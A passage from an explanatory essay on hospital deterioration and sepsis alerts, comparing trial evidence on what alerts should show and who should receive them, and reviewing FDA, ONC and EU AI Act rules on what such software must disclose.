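In interviews, clinicians asked why an alert had flagged a patient and what they should do. If a named action and a responsible recipient matter more than an explanation, alerts with both should do better in trials than alerts without them.

| Trial | What the alert carried | Who received it | Result with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | One-year risk of death | Hospital clinicians | No change in decisions or outcomes |
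| MARS-ED | 31-day risk of death | Treating physician | Treatment changed for 1 of 644 patients |
| Virginia display | Trend in risk | Ward staff | No change in main outcome |
| Kidney injury | Diagnosis, menu of tests | Anyone who could enter orders | No benefit; more deaths at two hospitals |
| PROMPT-HF | Missing drugs | Patient's outpatient clinician | More drugs prescribed |
| PROMPT-AHF | Missing drugs | Clinician entering orders | No increase in prescribing |
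| Electrocardiogram | Report and high-risk warning | Physician | Fewer deaths |
| CONCERN | Color, with contributing factors and trend a click away | Whole team | Fewer deaths |

The hypothesis fits the first five rows, where alerts that gave only a risk or a diagnosis achieved little and PROMPT-HF, which named a drug, changed prescribing. It doesn't fit the last three rows, because PROMPT-AHF named drugs and failed, and the two alerts that reduced deaths named no treatment.

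An alert seems to help when the clinician learns something new from it and can do something effective about it. The heart failure score and the emergency department score probably added little to what doctors already suspected. The kidney alert often gave doctors new information, but there was no proven treatment. The electrocardiogram warning and CONCERN's icon could reveal a danger that the doctor had missed, and the doctor could respond by examining the patient, monitoring them more closely or moving them to intensive care. Recommending a specific action helps most when the clinician wouldn't otherwise know what to do or would forget to do it, as with a missing drug.

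This explanation is also a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing trials that differ in their patients, hospitals and outcomes. It suggests that Mrs. Keller's alert should tell her nurse and doctor that her condition has changed and which of them should go and check on her. They already know how to examine an abdomen and don't need the alert to explain sepsis.

The evidence for making specific people responsible for each alert is weaker. At Stanford, the alert prompted a particular nurse and physician to meet. Kaiser Permanente sent each alert to a remote nurse, and TREWS recorded whether anyone had responded. All three had favorable results, but none came from a randomized trial, and each program included other changes. The kidney alert went to about seven people per patient, so each could assume that someone else would act. But CONCERN's alerts also went to a whole team, with no one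 assigned to respond, and its patients did better. Assigning responsibility is still a sensible precaution, because junior doctors describe leaving team alerts to their colleagues.

Whether showing reasons helps is even harder to judge. CONCERN let staff see the factors behind the color, and Rossetti and colleagues suggest that this helped doctors accept a warning based on nurses' subtle observations before the vital signs had changed. But every CONCERN unit had the same screen, so the trial can't separate the effect of the factors from the effect of the icon. The TREWS page also showed reasons, though its busy users seldom explored them.

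### A trial of the reasons themselves

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned live risk alerts to appear with or without an explanation. It is therefore unknown whether explanations bring nurses to the bedside sooner, help doctors dismiss false alerts safely, or lead to unnecessary antibiotics, though the experiments with written cases suggest that any of these could happen. It is also unknown whether an effect would last once staff had seen a few hundred alerts.

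One obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group, where p is the average rate of the outcome. Suppose that 10% of flagged patients die when the alert gives no reasons, and that reasons would cut this to 9%. The trial would need about 13,800 flagged patients in each group. At the Tufts rate, where the model flagged 14% of stays, that means nearly 200,000 hospital stays.

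A trial that measured what staff do would be much smaller. If giving reasons with the alert raised the share of flagged patients examined within 30 minutes from 40% to 45%, about 1,600 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would also need to count antibiotic use separately for patients with and without sepsis, since explanations that increased it equally in both could do more harm than good.

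If a trial compared alerts with and without reasons by randomizing individual patients, a doctor who learned from the reasons on one alert might apply the lesson to a patient whose alert gave none. Wilson and colleagues worried about similar spillover in the kidney trial. Randomizing whole wards avoids most of this but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

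A hospital could test reasons and actions together by comparing four versions of the same alert. For Mrs. Keller, the first would state only that her risk had passed the threshold. The second would add a reason, her rising heart rate. The third would instead add a task, an instruction for her nurse to examine the wound and repeat the measurements within ten minutes. The fourth would include both. Every patient would then help measure both the effect of adding a reason and the effect of adding a task.

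## What the law requires an alert to disclose

No published trial has tested whether clinicians respond better to a live alert when it gives reasons, but American and European law already rely on clinicians' ability to understand and question their software. Most of the information these laws call for goes into a manual or to the hospital that buys the system. No rule clearly requires the alert itself to show why a particular patient's score is high.

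### The independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision software from the definition of a device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
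2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

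The University of Virginia's display would probably fail the first condition because it used heart monitoring, whatever reasons it showed. Alerts based on charted measurements and laboratory results are more likely to meet that condition, so the third and fourth conditions matter most for them.

Software must meet the fourth condition only to stay outside device regulation. A maker whose software fails it can still sell the software as a device, usually after showing the FDA evidence that it is safe and works as intended. An alert that does not explain its basis can therefore be legal if the agency has reviewed it.

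According to the training organization CITI Program, the FDA recommends that software claiming the exemption come with a plain-language account of its intended use, users and patient population. The Digital Medicine Society also lists the required inputs, a description of the algorithm and the data used to validate it. The maker can put all of this in either the software or its labeling, so it could appear only in a manual that the nurse on duty has not read.

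### Time-critical alerts, in 2022 and 2026

FDA guidance is the agency's interpretation of the statute. It doesn't bind companies as the statute does, but it shows which products the agency expects to regulate. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the 2022 version narrowed the exemption considerably compared with a 2019 draft.

JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that, under the 2022 reading of the third condition, exempt software could not give a specific diagnostic or treatment output or support time-critical decisions. The FDA counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. Its examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. A sepsis alert therefore failed on both grounds. A general deterioration score names no disease,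 but it would still fail because clinicians need to respond to it quickly.

The FDA replaced this guidance in January 2026. The new version no longer lists time-critical decisions under the third condition, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains why this does not exempt urgent alerts, contrary to what some readers thought. The guidance still gives examples of urgent software that counts as a device, including a function that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Judging by that example, Kaiser Permanente's 12-hour deterioration alert would also seem to be a device. The FDA now also considers urgency under the fourth condition, reasoning that clinicians making urgent decisions generally can't review the basis of a recommendation before they act.

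The revision relaxed one rule. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Makers had felt pressure to list several options even in those cases, because a single recommendation looked like a directive. The change removes a reason to add unnecessary options, and physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment did no better with several options than with one. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), judges that the revision clarifies the agency's approach but does not fundamentally change it.

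Practice has been looser than the guidance. Hospitals began using Epic's first sepsis model in 2018 without FDA authorization. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on federal AI rules, notes that many decision tools inside hospital records fall outside the FDA's device review.

### Whether minutes are enough

The FDA argues that Congress exempted software because a professional would check its reasoning, and a clinician with only a few minutes doesn't have time to do that. Such a clinician is likely to rely primarily on the output, so the software no longer fits the reason for the exemption, and someone else has to check it beforehand. The agency also worries that automation bias grows under time pressure.

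The argument is persuasive if "the basis" means the whole calculation, because nobody can trace 66 inputs while Mrs. Keller waits, and a list of feature attributions wouldn't show whether the model had weighted the inputs correctly.

One objection is that the statute doesn't mention time. The test is what the maker intends the software to enable, and a maker can intend for clinicians to review the basis for an alert even if some are too busy to do so. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the agency had gone beyond what Congress wrote. The reply to the objection is that an intention has to be realistic, and a maker who designs an alert for a ten-minute decision can hardly intend a half-hour review.

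A second objection is that the fourth condition concerns reliance on software "to make a clinical diagnosis or treatment decision," and going to check on Mrs. Keller is neither. Her nurse can examine her first and then discuss treatment with the doctor, using the score as one piece of evidence among several. This is a good reason to regulate an alert that prompts a check more lightly than one that recommends antibiotics. But the statute requires reviewing the basis of the recommendation, and examining the patient does not do that. The objection also fails when a doctor two floors away orders treatment by phone because of the score.

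A third objection is that lack of time may not be the main reason clinicians miss errors in an AI system's advice. In experiments, clinicians accepted wrong advice even when they had no other patients waiting. If extra time doesn't reliably help people find errors, the distinction between urgent and unhurried decisions matters less than the FDA assumes. That would weaken the case for exempting slower software at least as much as the case for regulating alerts.

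When an alert is regulated as a medical device, part of the checking moves to the FDA, which can examine a validation study in a way that a nurse can't. But device status doesn't give the clinician more time, and the FDA can't establish how often the alert is right on a particular ward, because accuracy varies so much between hospitals.

### Source attributes

A separate federal rule covers electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified ones to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a certified system that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. According to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), the definition of a predictive tool covers any technology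 that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation to support a decision, which clearly includes sepsis alerts.

The attributes describe the tool and its development. They include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, its intended patients and the uses it is not suitable for
- the data it learned from and the inputs it uses, including demographic data such as race or age
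- how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and what the developer did to make it fair
- its known risks, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it

AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that organizations can use this information to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. In a February letter to the government, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

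A developer does not have to put any of this in the alert and can link to a separate page instead. Under the rule, users can reach the attributes "via direct display, drill down, or link out," according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). If Mrs. Keller's doctor followed the link and spent ten seconds on each of the 31 attributes, reading them would take more than five minutes. The doctor would learn how the model had performed in the developer's tests, but nothing about why Mrs. Keller's score was 68.

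The rule also applies only to predictive tools that the certified developer supplies as part of its product. A model that the hospital built or bought elsewhere can send alerts through the same record system, and the system's developer does not have to describe the model.

### A rule with three weeks left

The requirement is still in force in early December 2026 but ends on December 28, when a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 takes effect. ONC released the rule on October 26, and the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms the effective date. The rule keeps the decision-support criterion but removes the source attributes for predictive tools. ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification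 criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule cuts only 14 and revises seven.

According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It doesn't require them to tell the clinician who receives an alert what they find.

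The claim about clinicians is believable. Users of TREWS seldom had time for the explanations on its alert page, so few clinicians would open a separate document about training data. But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor these tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) made the same argument before the rule became final. A purchasing committee has time to read the label, and its decision determines which alerts doctors see for years.

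That argument is stronger than ONC's, because low use at the bedside shows only that the attributes were poorly suited to use there. From December 28, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it, and Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to review the information.

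### Europe's AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial sepsis alert should count as high-risk. A model that a hospital builds only for its own patients may not, because device law can exempt it from the assessment.

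These duties do not yet bind medical device makers. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028. A second proposal, from December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Hospitals signing contracts that run past 2027 should check the current text. In the meantime, EU device law already requires instructions covering a product's purpose, performance and limits.

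| Provision | What it calls for | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, inputs, risks and how to interpret the output | The hospital, in a document |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it | The clinician, through the screen or through training |
| Article 26 | Competent, trained staff with the authority to oversee it | The hospital, which must choose and support them |
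| Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision | The patient, on request, in some cases |

Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for its "deployer," the organization using it (here, the hospital), to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable." A maker could read this as permission to sell a model that gives no reasons for its scores, as long as the hospital can interpret them by other means, such as calibration figures and the alert's positive predictive value. On a stricter reading, a doctor who has never seen the manual cannot interpret a bare score like 68. Regulators and courts will have to settle which reading is right.

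Article 14 is the part of the Act most relevant to clinicians. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard it. The maker can meet part of this requirement through screen design and leave the rest to the hospital. An override button and an hour of training might satisfy the article, although training alone did not stop physicians from following a flawed chatbot in the trial that NEJM Clinician described. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time for oversight, so the FDA's question about a clinician with only minutes to act arises in Europe too.

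Article 86 gives patients the right to ask the deployer to explain how an AI system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them and that they think has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency triage systems but leaves out most other medical software. If a triage model in an emergency department had ranked Mrs. Keller as low priority, she could ask the hospital what part the model had played in that decision. The alert about her on the surgical ward would normally give her no such right, and the article doesn't entitle her nurse or doctor to an explanation in either place.
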